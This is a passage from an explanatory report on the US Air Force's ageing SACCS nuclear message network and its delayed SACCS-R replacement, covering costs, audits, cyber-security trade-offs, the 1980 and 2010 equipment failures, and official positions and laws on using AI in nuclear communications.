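The 2018 document dates the preliminary design review to September 2017, five months before the document came out. But a year later the U.S. Air Force listed the same review as work still to do. The change to NOVA is a likely reason, since engineers would have had to review the new design even if they had already approved the old one.

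The 2019 schedule is the latest detailed one made public, and the Air Force seems to have missed its dates too. Its budget requests for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 both included money for development after the system was due to be fully operational. According to HigherGov's summary of the 2025 request, the work included "technology maturation and risk reduction" to secure the new IP-based network. That is the name of the phase before Milestone B, and the 2019 schedule had that phase ending in June 2019. The Air Force may have returned to it for the IP design or may never have left it, but the summary doesn't make clear which.

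### What it has cost

The table shows research and development spending on the budget line that includes SACCS-R. The figures through fiscal year 2018 come from Air Force documents, and those for 2019 through 2024 come from HigherGov. The last three come from the *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), a list of research budget lines from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

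| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8 | Actual |
| 2017 | 5.9 | Actual |
| 2018 | 12.9 | Actual |
| 2019 | 17.8 | Actual |
| 2020 | 25.3 | Actual |
| 2021 | 30.1 | Actual |
| 2022 | 11.7 | Actual |
| 2023 | 17.9 | Actual |
| 2024 | 24.7 | Enacted |
| 2025 | 13.3 | Actual |
| 2026 | 13.4 | Enacted |
| 2027 | 44.4 | Requested |

The total for 2016 through 2025 is about $163 million, but not all of it went to SACCS-R. Since the 2017 document, the Air Force could also spend money from this budget line on several other nuclear communications systems, including terminals for emergency action messages and a secure telephone network. Congress added a total of $15 million in fiscal years 2018 and 2019 for planning the wider NC3 architecture. In 2018 this extra work took more than half of the year's money, leaving about $6.0 million for SACCS-R.

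Without those additions, the total through 2025 is about $148 million. This is an upper limit on the program's research and development spending, because some of the money may have gone to other work in later years. In fiscal year 2020, for example, the Air Force requested $18.2 million, all for SACCS-R, but actual spending on the line was $25.3 million. The difference may be another addition from Congress.

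Defense officials told GAO in 2016 that a full replacement would cost $60 million, which was almost certainly too low. The estimate could hold only if well over half of the $148 million went to other work, and that sum doesn't include equipment, which the Air Force buys from a separate procurement account. In 2019 that account showed about $14.6 million for fiscal years 2018 through 2024.

Unspent money is another sign of slow progress. The Air Force cut its 2025 request partly because it still had funds from earlier years, according to HigherGov. A program usually has money left over when contracts or tests happen later than planned.

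The 2027 request is more than three times the amount for 2026. In early 2024 the Air Force expected to need $24.2 million in 2026 and $14.5 million in 2027, but it received much less than that for 2026 and then requested much more for 2027. The Department of War's list doesn't explain the amounts. Some of the increase may be for work postponed from 2026, or it may be for the other systems on the same budget line. The Air Force's whole research budget would also grow by about 30 percent in 2027, and its line for the Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network, which includes equipment for missile launch centers, would grow from $98.5 million to $254.8 million.

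### What auditors have examined

GAO has reviewed nuclear communications programs several times, but its main public reviews did not cover SACCS-R. In 2015 it examined seven programs, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) covered eight, counting stages of the same program separately. These included new radio receivers, satellite terminals and a voice conferencing system for the president. GAO chose programs that were among the largest by cost or that served critical needs, such as communication between senior leaders. SACCS-R had a budget of about $6 million in 2017 and was probably too small to attract GAO's attention.

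In 2017 the Air Force counted 62 component systems in its part of NC3. Officials told GAO that they had come to understand what these systems needed in the short term but lacked the resources to plan for the long term. SACCS fits this description. By then the Air Force had spent four years replacing the system's disk drives, while the plan for the whole network kept changing.

The auditors also found that four programs had compressed schedules, in which any problem could cause a delay. Two others planned to enter development without a key engineering review that checks whether the requirements are feasible and affordable. SACCS-R did schedule a preliminary design review before Milestone B, but by 2019 the plan allowed only about a month between the two, which left little time to fix any problems found in the review.

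GAO also writes classified reports on NC3, so Congress may know more about SACCS-R than the public does. Almost all the public evidence on the program's progress comes from the Air Force, which runs it.

### How Sentinel's delays affect the network

Sentinel's costs rose so far above the original estimate that they triggered the Nunn-McCurdy process, which requires the Pentagon to reassess a program and justify continuing it. A senior Pentagon official then withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B approval and its official baselines, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). The program has been restructuring since.

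The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026), a February statement, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a new Milestone B decision and the early 2030s for the first operational capability. The Air Force now plans to build new silos instead of refurbishing 450 old ones. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, repeated both dates to Congress in April, in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026).

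GAO was less confident. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Software Development "Slower Than Anticipated," GAO Says* reports that program officials were worried about the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, because software progress was slow. In July, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some of the Pentagon's costliest programs were delaying milestones. The Sentinel program was still restructuring at the time and had significant cost, schedule and design problems, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO: Nuclear modernization programs show mixed progress* (2026).

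Because of the delays, the SACCS-R adapter for the old consoles may have to last much longer than its designers expected. In 2021 the Air Force planned to retire Minuteman III in 2036. Program officials have since told GAO that they could keep the missile in service until 2050 if they manage the risks, according to Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* (2025).

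The delays also make it harder to design the connection to Sentinel. Engineers need to know what equipment the new launch centers will contain and how it will exchange messages, and these details could change while the program is being restructured. General Stephen Davis, head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate in April that the Air Force would field Sentinel in increments. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), he said the first increment would be fully certified and have trained personnel, and later ones would add capabilities. During the transition, the network will probably have to send the same orders to old centers through the adapter and to new ones through the Sentinel link.

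Some of the old equipment may move into the new system, so the first Sentinel launch centers may differ less from the current ones than the phrase "full-scale replacement" suggests. HigherGov's *NC3 Integration* describes a separate budget line with a $40.1 million request for fiscal year 2026, almost double the previous year's amount. One of the main purposes of this funding is to integrate Minuteman III's communications into Sentinel, by buying new equipment and transferring some that the Air Force already has.

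GAO has urged the Air Force to write a plan for managing the risks of the whole transition. In February 2026 the Air Force had an overall strategy but still lacked detailed tools to identify, assess and respond to those risks, according to Military Times (2026).

### What is in service now

The Air Force does not appear to have announced that SACCS-R is in operation. Neither Davis nor Gebara named SACCS or its replacement in their statements to Congress in April 2026, although both statements had sections on nuclear communications. Davis described the NC3 systems that the president relies on as "built on Cold War-era architecture".

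Davis did report that the Air Force had finished upgrading the emergency communications terminals in missile launch centers and was installing new very low frequency receivers. It was also developing a "resilient, non-space-based digital communications network". That description fits SACCS-R, which runs over land lines, but it could also fit a radio network or a different project.

Some SACCS-R equipment may already be at Air Force sites. The fiscal 2025 request covered hardware purchases and site modifications, and the label "2.0" implies an earlier version. The most plausible reading is that the Air Force has installed parts of the new system, or is preparing to, while it continues to develop the IP network and the link to Sentinel. This is an inference from short budget descriptions, and any installed parts could instead be upgrades to the old network.

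The confirmed changes are smaller. Solid-state storage has replaced the floppy disks, and some software has been rewritten. The Air Force has not made public whether SACCS-R has passed Milestone B or Milestone C, how many sites have new equipment, or when it now expects to finish. It also has not confirmed whether any of the IBM Series/1 computers still carry messages.

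## Were the old, isolated machines safer than networked replacements?

Several officers responsible for US nuclear forces have said publicly that old equipment protects those forces from hackers. In the best-known example, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that runs SACCS, told Insinna in 2019, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is a machine's numerical address on an Internet Protocol network. The Washington Times (2019) reported a stronger claim, that people considered SACCS unhackable because it was older than the internet.

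Two generals had made the case earlier and more carefully. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in March 2013 that much of the nuclear command and control system was old. Some of its links ran point to point over dedicated wires, which made it "very difficult for an external cyber threat to emerge", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization*. Major General Jack Weinstein, then commander of the land-based missile force, said in CBS News' *60 Minutes* report *Who's minding the nukes?* (2014) that older systems provided "huge safety" against some cyber problems. Engineers had analyzed the force's whole network a few years earlier, found it secure and advised the Air Force to leave it alone "for right now".

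The three officers were talking about different equipment. Rossi meant SACCS, Kehler meant nuclear command and control as a whole, and Weinstein was answering a question about the old computers and floppy disks in a launch center. None of them called the old machines perfect. Kehler told the senators "We don't know what we don't know" and agreed that the military needed fuller and more regular checks.

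The argument that the old machines were safer rests on four claims: they can't be reached from the internet, few outsiders understand the technology, the software is small and rarely changes, and the Air Force controls who can touch the equipment. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

### No route in from the internet

This claim has the most evidence. SACCS ran over dedicated lines, which shut out the many attackers who work only remotely, because a person on the internet can send data only to machines with some connection to it.

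*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), an essay on nuclear modernization, attributes the old system's protection from cyberattack more to its wiring than to the age of its machines. Many senior military leaders thought the cyber threat to the existing NC3 system was "fairly minimal". Engineers had already modernized some of its components but had connected them to the old point-to-point wiring, which preserved the protection. By the same reasoning, a new computer on a dedicated line would be as hard to reach from the internet as an IBM Series/1, and connecting a Series/1 to a shared network would remove much of its advantage.

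Critics reply that isolation is rarely complete, because people have to carry software, data and spare parts to isolated machines. In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised classified networks at the Department of Defense. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a January 2013 report from a panel that advises the department, cites the case as evidence that adversaries were already inside US networks. The other standard example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The plant had no internet connection. Stuxnet nonetheless made its centrifuges spin until they broke, and it had probably been there for a year before anyone discovered it, according to The Record's *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable?*

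Organizations also tend to overestimate how isolated their systems are. When the Department of Energy said in 2020 that a breach had reached only its business networks, many security specialists were wary because they had often found connections between supposedly separate networks. SACCS had several acknowledged links to other military systems.

Supporters of the old machines can fairly reply that the flash drive attack and Stuxnet both relied on ordinary commercial computers, which could run a Windows program once somebody had carried it in. A Series/1 has nowhere to plug in a flash drive and cannot run Windows programs. Stuxnet also appears to have been the work of two governments' intelligence services, so isolation at least made the attack harder to carry out. This argument does not apply to the Windows PCs that the Air Force had attached to SACCS by 2000.

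General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, raised a different problem at the 2013 hearing. Military systems depend on power and communications grids that the military does not control. Backup generators and independent routes help, but Alexander said they made the job much more complicated. An isolated network can therefore stop working because of a problem in one of these grids, which are not isolated.

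### Few outsiders understand the technology

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, told The Record that many nuclear systems are so old that very few people "know how to get at them". An attacker who knows modern computers would have to learn the Series/1, its assembly language and a set of message rules that no other network uses.

But the equipment was never secret. IBM sold the Series/1 to businesses, and the Air Force's operating manual for SACCS is public. A foreign government with enough patience could train people on the same type of machine.

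A Cold War spying case also gives reason to doubt that isolation kept the old machines safe. From the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence collected every keystroke from 16 IBM Selectric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The typewriters came from the same maker and period as the Series/1 and had no software or network connection. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off.

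Unfamiliar equipment can be as hard to defend as to attack. In 2013, Senator James Inhofe asked Alexander whether the government was neglecting the security of its old mainframe computers. Alexander agreed that they needed more protection and said that defenders did not normally look at them. SACCS ran on minicomputers, but the same risk applies to any machine that modern security tools do not support and few security specialists have used.

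Whether unfamiliarity is worth much depends on the attacker. The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers:

- Tiers I and II mostly use flaws that are already known.
- Tiers III and IV have the skill to discover new flaws.
- Tiers V and VI can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected.

An unfamiliar old computer should stop most attackers in the lowest tiers, because their ready-made tools will not work on it. It would only slow down a government in the top tiers. In 2013 the board put just a few countries in those tiers, including China and Russia, which are also the countries most likely to be interested in US nuclear communications.

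### The software is small and rarely changes

A SACCS computer loaded its whole program from one 8-inch floppy disk. The largest common disks of that size held about a megabyte, enough for roughly 500,000 two-byte instructions. The Defense Science Board reported that commercial operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code, about 100 times that number. The board estimated that fully testing a system that complex would take years, even with the best equipment.

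Lin has often explained why small programs are safer. People always want a computer to do more, and each new function makes the program more complex, with more places where a mistake could go unnoticed. The 2021 essay quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said in 1980 that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. SACCS handled short texts and little else, so it was closer to the simple kind.

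The software was small, but programmers at Offutt were still rewriting parts of it in 2019, and every revision can introduce a mistake. Software that never changes, however, keeps all its existing mistakes, including any that an attacker has found.

Long service is some evidence of quality. The old NC3 system has never failed catastrophically, and its operators have spent decades fixing problems as they came up. A new system cannot have such a record, and it is most vulnerable at the start, before users have found the first round of faults.

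However, ordinary use mostly reveals accidental faults. An attacker looks for unusual conditions that normal traffic would never produce, so a program can run well for 30 years and still contain a serious security flaw. Detecting such flaws requires deliberate testing, and in 2013 the Defense Science Board found that most US nuclear systems had not had an end-to-end assessment against a top-tier cyberattack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the land-based missile force. Kehler said that reviews had since become more frequent and had revealed no significant vulnerability.

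### The Air Force controls who can touch the machines

If an attacker cannot reach a network from outside, the main concern is the people with access to the equipment. SACCS had guarded rooms, security clearances and numbered disks. Technicians in the missile fields must work on nuclear missiles in pairs, partly so that each can prevent sabotage by the other.

Tests of other US weapon systems suggest that insiders and others who can get near the equipment are hard to defend against. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2021) summarizes attempts by Department of Defense testers to break into these systems. Some security measures stopped remote users but not insiders or "nearsiders", presumably people who can get close to the equipment without being authorized to use it. Operators sometimes detected the testers and did nothing. Program officials insisted that their systems were secure and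 dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The tests show that officials' confidence in a system is poor evidence of its security, although they don't show that SACCS had the same weaknesses.

Suppliers are a risk for both old and new machines. The Defense Science Board found that counterfeit parts from commercial supply chains were widespread in military systems. For the old computers, The Record reports that spare parts often came from eBay, where a buyer may know little about a part's history. The repair shop at Offutt reduced this risk by rebuilding boards instead of replacing them. A modern chip can contain more than two billion transistors, often comes from an overseas factory and is almost impossible to inspect fully. A simple board from the 1980s is much easier to check, if somebody still knows what it should look like.

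Maintaining old equipment gives more people a legitimate reason to handle it. When a machine breaks down often, technicians have to visit it frequently, and its parts travel to and from a workshop. Newer equipment should need fewer visits, but a vendor may want to service it remotely, which would open a route into the system that the old network never had.

Weak monitoring can leave an intrusion unnoticed even where physical security is good. The Defense Science Board reported that investigators often found intrusions that had gone undetected for a year or more. SACCS printed security notices and kept a message journal, but those records would show little about a hidden change to a circuit board.

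### Secrecy, integrity and availability

"Safe" covers three properties of a message network. Secrecy means outsiders cannot read the messages. Integrity means messages arrive unaltered and nobody can insert a false one. Availability means the network works when people need it.

Old, isolated equipment is fairly good for secrecy because stolen data has few ways out. It also helps integrity because outsiders have fewer places from which to alter a message, although a worn-out part can still corrupt one.

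Age does the most harm to availability. In 2014, CBS News found examples at a launch center near F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The crew could not close the outer door that protects the corridor to the capsule. It had been broken for years and was propped open with a crowbar. Missile officers called their telephones "awful" and said they sometimes could not dial out, though launch orders arrive by other systems. Factories had stopped making many of the capsule's parts, so the Air Force had to work out how to make its own. In 2019, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called NC3 reliable and effective but said its ability to function would be in question within about a decade.

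A nuclear message network cannot trade integrity for availability, because the always/never requirement demands both. Two well-documented failures, in 1980 and 2010, show how old military equipment could lose each without an attack. Neither failure involved SACCS.

### June 1980: a faulty chip reports missiles

At its center in Colorado, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from warning satellites and radars. Its computers sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command at Offutt, the Pentagon's command center and a backup in Maryland. NORAD also sent these posts continuous test messages to show that the lines were working. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

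Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the false alert of June 3, 1980, for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered the alert crews to go to their aircraft and start their engines. NORAD, when asked, had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles. The Pentagon's command center then began to receive reports of submarine-launched missiles too.

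Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and some of them sent their data directly to the command posts.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. These conferences bring in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the standard response.

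Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a memo that month, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the June 3 incident had lasted about 30 minutes. According to the memo, the same component had produced a six-second false warning on May 28. After June 3, NORAD changed its software to recognize the error if it recurred. On the afternoon of June 6, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. The new software did not identify the error at once, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

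Investigators traced the fault to an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's results into message form. The failing chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s in messages to some command posts. A 2 in the hundreds place would change a count of zero missiles to 200. The chip cost 46 cents, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents on false alarms. Brown told Carter that some doubt remained about the cause, but four months later Hart and Goldwater reported the faulty chip as the settled cause.

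A good design allows for the occasional failure of a cheap part. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged the failures preventable and blamed procedural errors and software design. The test message looked like a real warning, no program compared the outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending. In later testimony, GAO (1985) also blamed lax test procedures.

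NORAD's main corrections addressed those weaknesses directly:

| Weakness | Correction |
|---|---|
| Test messages had the format of an attack warning | A new format that reports only the state of the line |
| No check between a message's input and its output | Programs that trace each message through its preparation |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm if one reports missiles |
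| Strategic Air Command sent crews to their aircraft at any sign of attack | Under most conditions, the duty officer first compares NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors |

The false warnings came from an error inside NORAD's own equipment, so isolation from outsiders could not have prevented them. Encryption would not have helped either, because the number was already wrong when the message reached the line. The officers avoided a worse mistake because they had a second source of data that did not pass through the faulty device.

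Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They described "an air of confusion" after the officers dismissed the data. They also wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false reports. NORAD officials told them that computers and communications equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

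### October 2010: a squadron loses contact with 50 missiles

In October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren lost contact with a full squadron of 50 nuclear missiles for just under an hour. According to the 2021 essay, the cause was an improperly installed circuit card. The missiles were still in their silos and under guard, but the crews could not monitor them in the normal way.

Weinstein told CBS News that the Air Force had lost "status monitoring", which he called serious but not dangerous because of the missiles' safety features. Officials also said that crews could have launched the 50 missiles through backup systems, according to Inkstick's *Can you hack a nuke*. If so, the failure affected the usual means of launching more than the ability to carry out an order. But crews that cannot monitor their missiles also cannot report the missiles' condition to headquarters.

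A squadron's five launch centers take turns transmitting on shared cables, so equipment at one center that transmits at the wrong moment could interfere with the other four. This is the most likely explanation for how one badly fitted card could affect so many missiles, although the published accounts do not describe the failure step by step.

The cables run underground between launch centers and silos and have no connection to the internet, but this isolation did not prevent the fault. The immediate repair would have been to fit the card correctly, but according to Inkstick, there is some evidence that the same error had disconnected missiles a couple of times before 2010. If so, the Air Force had fixed the earlier cases without removing the underlying weakness.

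The incident also shows why monitoring matters on an isolated network. When 50 missiles disappear from the screens, crews need to know quickly whether the cause is a loose part or a deliberate attack. That is harder to determine on a network with few diagnostic tools.

### What a private IP network adds

A machine on a private IP network has an IP address, but a stranger on the internet cannot send it a packet unless some device joins the two networks. Using IP in the SACCS replacement therefore does not by itself put nuclear orders on the internet. Rossi overlooks this in equating having an IP address with being open to hackers.

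Moving to an IP network changes what can happen after something goes wrong. The Federation of American Scientists counted 93 sites in 1999. Connecting them in a hierarchy takes at least 92 lines, and a faulty or hostile terminal can directly reach only its neighbors on those lines. On an IP network with no internal barriers, any site could send packets to any other, for 4,278 possible pairs. The old network prevented many of these direct connections because it had no line between the sites. On an IP network, engineers can block most of them with router rules, but the rules have to be correct and stay correct.

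Banks, hospitals and telephone companies may use the same commercial routers and operating systems as the Air Force, so a flaw found in one place exists in all of them. Attackers can buy the equipment and study it at leisure. They can also attack a supplier, as in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, when compromised software from one company reached many of its customers.

The new network has advantages for its defenders. Security companies make monitoring tools for IP networks, and many Air Force technicians already know how to run them. When another customer discovers a flaw, the manufacturer usually issues a patch that the Air Force can install too. Spare parts are available, and routers can send traffic around a broken line.

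| | Old point-to-point network | Private IP network |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route from the internet | None | None, if nobody connects the two |
| What one hostile terminal can reach | The computers on its own lines | Potentially every machine, unless rules prevent it |
| Flaws in common with civilian systems | Few, apart from the PCs | Many |
| Tools for spotting an intrusion | Few | Many, if trained people use them |
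| Correcting a known flaw | Slow, and dependent on a few specialists | Faster, after testing |
| Replacing a failed part | Difficult | Easy while the product is on sale |

Software updates to a nuclear network could give attackers a way in, and they can also contain accidental errors. The Defense Science Board listed software patching among the channels that could activate a tampered chip. The Air Force therefore has to test each patch before installing it, and the network stays exposed during testing to the flaw the patch is meant to fix.

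Wider connections may be a bigger problem than IP itself. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, Kehler's successor, told Congress that the military was moving from hardwired links to a "networked IP-based national C3 architecture". Hyten said in 2020 that NC3 would operate partly within the single network the Pentagon was planning for sensors and weapons from every service. A shared network costs less and gives commanders more information. But an enemy that attacked it during a conventional war might damage nuclear communications by accident, or convince US leaders that a nuclear attack was coming.

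For these reasons the Defense Science Board recommended keeping some forces separate from the general military network. It accepted that this would make them slightly less capable in normal times because it would make them far more capable under cyberattack. Federal News Network reported that a later task force of the board advised against making new nuclear weapon systems "networked by default". Hyten also spent six months visiting companies and research centers to find ways of protecting the next system, Machi (2019) reported in *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*.

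### How AI tools that find flaws change the comparison

AI tools can now find software flaws much faster than human reviewers can. This weakens the claim that old systems are safe because few people understand them, since AI models can read assembly language even when few programmers can. But an attacker would still need a copy of the program for the model to examine, and SACCS software, unlike a commercial router's, was not on sale. The attacker would also still need a way to connect to an isolated machine.

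The Air Force has its own code, so it could use such tools on the old software before an adversary got hold of it. Small programs benefit most because a tool can examine all of the code thoroughly and people can then check the results. Fixing the flaws would be harder, because somebody would have to change decades-old code, test the result on scarce hardware and get the system certified again. A squadron with only a few people who could make those fixes would get limited use from a long list of flaws.

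Attackers and manufacturers are more evenly matched in commercial software, because both can use AI tools to look for flaws in the same products. Manufacturers with large engineering teams can correct many flaws quickly, so the main weakness becomes the delay before each customer installs the patches. A private nuclear network that needs months of testing for every update could fall behind attackers, although its separation from the internet would make the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

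As people get better at finding software flaws, small programs and quick repairs become more valuable. The old network's programs were small, and the new network should be quick to repair. A replacement could have both advantages if its designers kept the message-handling software small and put it on hardware they could easily patch.

None of this would have prevented the failures of 1980 and 2010. A software analysis tool might have detected that NORAD never compared its outgoing messages with their source, but it could not have found a failing chip or a badly fitted card.

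### When each side is right

The officers who defended the old machines are right that isolated machines are safer from a remote attacker with no inside help. They are also right to prefer a small, well-understood system to a new one with many extra functions. Their case depends on keeping the dedicated wiring and few links to other systems, regularly testing the defenses by trying to break in, and maintaining a supply of working parts and skilled repairers.

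The critics are right that isolation alone would not stop a government that can recruit an insider, tamper with a part or wait for years. They are also right that each year of wear makes the old machines more likely to break down and harder to repair. Because the network's main job is to deliver an order on time, breakdowns may be a greater danger than hacking.

A private IP network would be safer than SACCS if the Air Force kept it physically separate from other networks, limited which machines could communicate, monitored it constantly and patched it promptly. It would be less safe if the Air Force used it to combine nuclear orders with general military traffic, or if users kept asking for new functions. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* recommends that designers start by defining the minimum functions that nuclear operations require and building a simple working system that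 performs only those. A system limited to those functions could also serve as an independent backup if the main system failed or an enemy compromised it.

Lin also recommends running the old and new systems side by side for years and comparing their results. American University's *Book Review* of Lin's book explains that operators can use the old system to check the new one for mistakes because the old system is relatively invulnerable to cyberattack. Running both would require more people and money, which Lin considers worthwhile. The old computers would also have to keep working throughout, but the Department of Defense expected SACCS to last only until 2030.

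## Where has AI been proposed for handling nuclear messages, and what do the rules allow?

SACCS has routed messages and summarized reports automatically since the 1960s, using rules written by programmers. AI would be the first software in the network whose behavior came from data instead.

### Fixed rules and learned ones

The old network followed fixed rules, such as the limit of 50 addresses per message. Programmers wrote each rule, operators could look it up in the manual, and the network always handled the same message the same way under the same conditions.

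Developers build a learned system by collecting many examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. Suppose a launch center receives two copies of an order, one slightly garbled by radio noise. A fixed rule that compares texts character by character would treat them as different messages. A system trained on past traffic could estimate that they are probably the same order and show the crew only one. It could also mistake two different but similar-looking orders for the same one, and the crew could not look up the reason in a manual.

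Whether software learns doesn't determine whether a person stays in control. Engineers could write a fixed-rule program that launched a missile with nobody present, while a program trained on data might only suggest which circuit board a technician should test first.

### Maintenance data and old code

The most concrete plan is to use AI for missile maintenance, not for handling nuclear messages. In August 2026, TechRadar reported that the Air Force had asked industry for an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to organize data on the Minuteman III missile. The data sit in about 60 unconnected systems, including local hard drives. The agent would gather design drawings, maintenance records and other files into one interface in near real time, which should save staff much of the work of compiling them by hand. Earlier attempts to combine the data had failed. The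 first phase would cover only unclassified data subject to release controls, though the Air Force might later add secret material.

These 60 systems are different from the 62 component systems that the Air Force counted in its part of NC3 in 2017. The notice is about records, and it gives AI no role in launching or operating missiles. Officials insisted that people would still make those decisions. At the time of the report, the Air Force had not chosen a contractor. It had separately awarded $31 million to the company Air, formerly Govini, to support the missile fleet, partly by tracking supply chain risks.

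The Air Force can't ease its maintenance problem by retiring missiles. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, has long required it to deploy at least 400 of them. The act for fiscal year 2026 made that requirement permanent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*

A similar tool could help SACCS maintainers search their old technical orders. AI models could also help programmers translate the network's assembly-language software into a modern language, though the Air Force would still have to prove that the translated software worked.

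### Sorting reports and warnings

Some of the AI work closest to nuclear command deals with warning data, which arrive before a president decides anything. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes two projects. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that identifies likely missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. The hoped-for benefits are faster analysis and fewer false alarms, but Agahi gives no test results for the Northrop Grumman software.

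SACCS carries force status reports. If these arrive on fixed forms, an ordinary program can add them up exactly, so a machine-learning system would bring little benefit. It would be more useful for free text, such as the intelligence reports that the network also carried in the 1990s, because a fixed-rule program can't summarize ordinary prose well.

Agahi is cautious even about the warning projects. AI may be good at detecting a launch, but judging whether the launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. As an example of the danger, Agahi cites a conventional war, the 2026 war against Iran, in which US forces used AI to identify targets. A strike on an elementary school in Minab on February 28 killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

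### Faults, intrusions and routes

Agahi also suggests that AI could alert operators to false warnings from broken sensors by looking for unusual patterns in the readings. This idea is only under discussion. It would have been little help in the false alert of June 1980, when the sensors were working and the fault arose later, in the outgoing messages. NORAD's correction did not require machine learning, though a machine-learning system monitoring the messages might have detected the implausible missile counts that the officers noticed.

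AI could also monitor the network for intruders. The Cybersecurity Operations Cells that the Air Force planned for SACCS-R would be an obvious place to use it. Commercial security products often use machine learning to flag unusual traffic, so AI could enter a nuclear network through a routine purchase, even if no one had proposed using AI in nuclear command.

Official support for AI in communications links is more general. Mondaq's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* reports that Congress named stronger "critical strategic communications" in the act as one opportunity from AI. That could include choosing routes for messages. A program might learn from past outages which lines tend to fail together, and move traffic before they do. Because headquarters can send an EAM over several paths at once, better routing would probably help everyday reports more than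 orders.

### Checking an order, or acting on one

AI could help a missile crew check a message by comparing copies from different receivers and marking the characters that differ. Such a tool would be close to the most sensitive step in the system, when officers decide whether an order is genuine. The Air Force's notice and the two warning projects do not involve this step.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) goes much further, discussing how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate, but has less reason to doubt a machine that the leader cannot call off. That also makes the machine dangerous, because nobody could stop it after a false alarm. The article is an academic discussion, not a government plan. Supporters of other uses of AI reject the idea. *AI in the nuclear fight?* (Peters, 2026) argues that AI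 could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but that responsible governments "cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons.

None of the official projects described above, for missile records, intelligence or missile tracking, would let AI interpret an EAM or act on one.

US Strategic Command has taken the same position. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. In summer 2026 a team from the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit group, visited the command's Deterrence Symposium to discuss early findings from the institute's research on AI in NC3 (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). The discussion did not commit the command to anything.

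### What Congress has enacted

Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025 is the provision that comes closest to message handling. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its central sentence. Under it, the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, and the sentence names three areas:

- how weapons systems function
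- "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

The middle item covers how a crew checks an EAM, and it does not prohibit using AI for that. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the section as meaning that AI should not "alter" validation, but the enacted sentence is less strict. A tool that helped a crew spot a garbled character would alter validation and might well make it more reliable.

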